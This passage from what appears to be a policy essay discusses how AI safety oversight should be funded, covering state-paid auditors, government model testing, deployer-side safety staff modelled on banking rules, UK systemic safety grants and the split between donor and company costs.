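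It would be better for the state to choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies. From 2027, Illinois will collect such a levy to cover its own costs, so this would be a fairly small change. The government could also do the checking itself, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks might be faster and more independent while there are so few companies. But the institute criticises a proposed American framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Government inspectors don't depend on the company for money, but they achieve little without enough staff.

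Research funding can have the same conflict of interest. Four AI companies and several donors set up the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* in 2023 with more than $10 million. An outside institute ran it at first, but the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' forum has managed the fund since. Pooling the money means no single company pays a researcher, but it doesn't help a researcher whose findings would embarrass all the companies.

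### Safety work outside AI companies

Hospitals, banks and schools make many of the decisions that determine whether an AI system harms anyone. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that each needs its own staff responsible for AI safety. A model's developer can't know whether a hospital's agent needs to change patient records or only read them.

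The essay's best precedent is banking. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance that makes each bank responsible for the mathematical models it uses, even if it bought them from someone else. A separate validation team and the bank's internal auditors have to check each model, as do the people who own it. Airlines also keep their own safety staff, however well Boeing or Airbus builds the aircraft. The essayist credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with helping to extend the argument from cybersecurity to eight other fields, so the precedents are a collection of favourable cases, not a systematic survey. The precedents also suggest that organisations hire such staff largely because regulators require it.

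Without that pressure, organisations are adopting AI faster than they are adding staff to oversee it. The essay reports that 70 per cent of banking firms use AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12 per cent describe their governance strategy as well defined and resourced. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries, about 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance, but around half of the governance specialists sat in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. These specialists may be good at writing policies on AI agents but unable to tell whether a particular agent has too many permissions.

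Donors can't pay for all these people. If 10,000 hospitals and schools each hired one at $100,000 a year, the annual total would be $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Donors could more sensibly pay for things that many organisations can share, such as training courses, model contracts and a confidential way to exchange reports of near misses.

The UK's systemic safety grants also fund research whose results others can share, on AI in settings such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The 20 projects can receive at most £200,000 each, or £4 million in total, about a seventh of the money for the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the projects as still in progress and gives no findings, so it is too early to judge their value. The grants' main weakness is that a team can develop a good way to oversee language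 models in clinics without any clinic adopting it. The institute's newer Challenge Fund pays researchers monthly as they report on milestones. If the next round of systemic grants did the same, one milestone could be a trial in a working clinic or bank.

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Narayanan and Kapoor's email scanners, for example, can catch a malicious attachment even if an open-weight model with no safeguards wrote the message. Others, such as a paper appointment book that a clinic can use when its AI scheduler fails, limit the damage from mistakes. In the Medicare case, newer software on the portal might have kept the agent out. Preparing society for AI in this way overlaps with the OpenAI Foundation's work on biological threats and cybersecurity.

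These defences don't depend on AI companies' cooperation, which is a great advantage. But most are ordinary security or public health measures that somebody should be paying for anyway. If a donor buys a hospital new security software, the hospital may cut its own security budget by the same amount.

### Who should pay for what

Donations for work that a company would have to pay for anyway mostly save the company money. Such work includes keeping test networks offline, monitoring agents, staffing a desk for reports of self-harm, searching old records for break-ins, and the Illinois audits, which the law already requires companies to buy. A company that runs a risky system should treat this work as an operating cost.

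Charitable funding is more useful where a company's money would make the findings hard to trust, or where no single organisation benefits enough to pay. It can support independent testers and their legal help, common formats for test results, and training for public services. It can also pay for the first attempt at a new practice, such as one rival inspecting another, and for campaigns to change the law. Omidyar Network (2026), which helped fund the study by Strauss and colleagues, wrote to the legislator who introduced AB 1405 in support of both California bills. Such a letter costs almost nothing, and the resulting law will apply to every auditor working under it.

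Founders Pledge's grants for European tests are a borderline case. The AI Office needed the tests before a deadline and probably would have lacked them without the grants. But a regulator that gets its tests from donors has less reason to ask for a proper budget. Such grants make most sense with a fixed end date, after which the public budget or a levy on companies pays for the tests.

The schemes that donors and governments have already priced are cheap compared with total AI safety funding. At their highest figures, the inspection prize, the systemic safety grants, Founders Pledge's five grants from early 2026 and one year of California's register add up to about $36 million, or 2 per cent of the total in Manifund's 2026 column. A serious programme of inspections and telemetry research would cost more, but companies, rather than donors, would pay much of the extra cost.

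Donors cannot make a company hand over its telemetry, report a break-in or delay a release, so only a state can deal with a company that refuses to cooperate. Illinois has begun to use this power for catastrophic risks. In product design, a company that profits from keeping people in conversation has little reason to volunteer for one of California's audits, so a state would have to require one.
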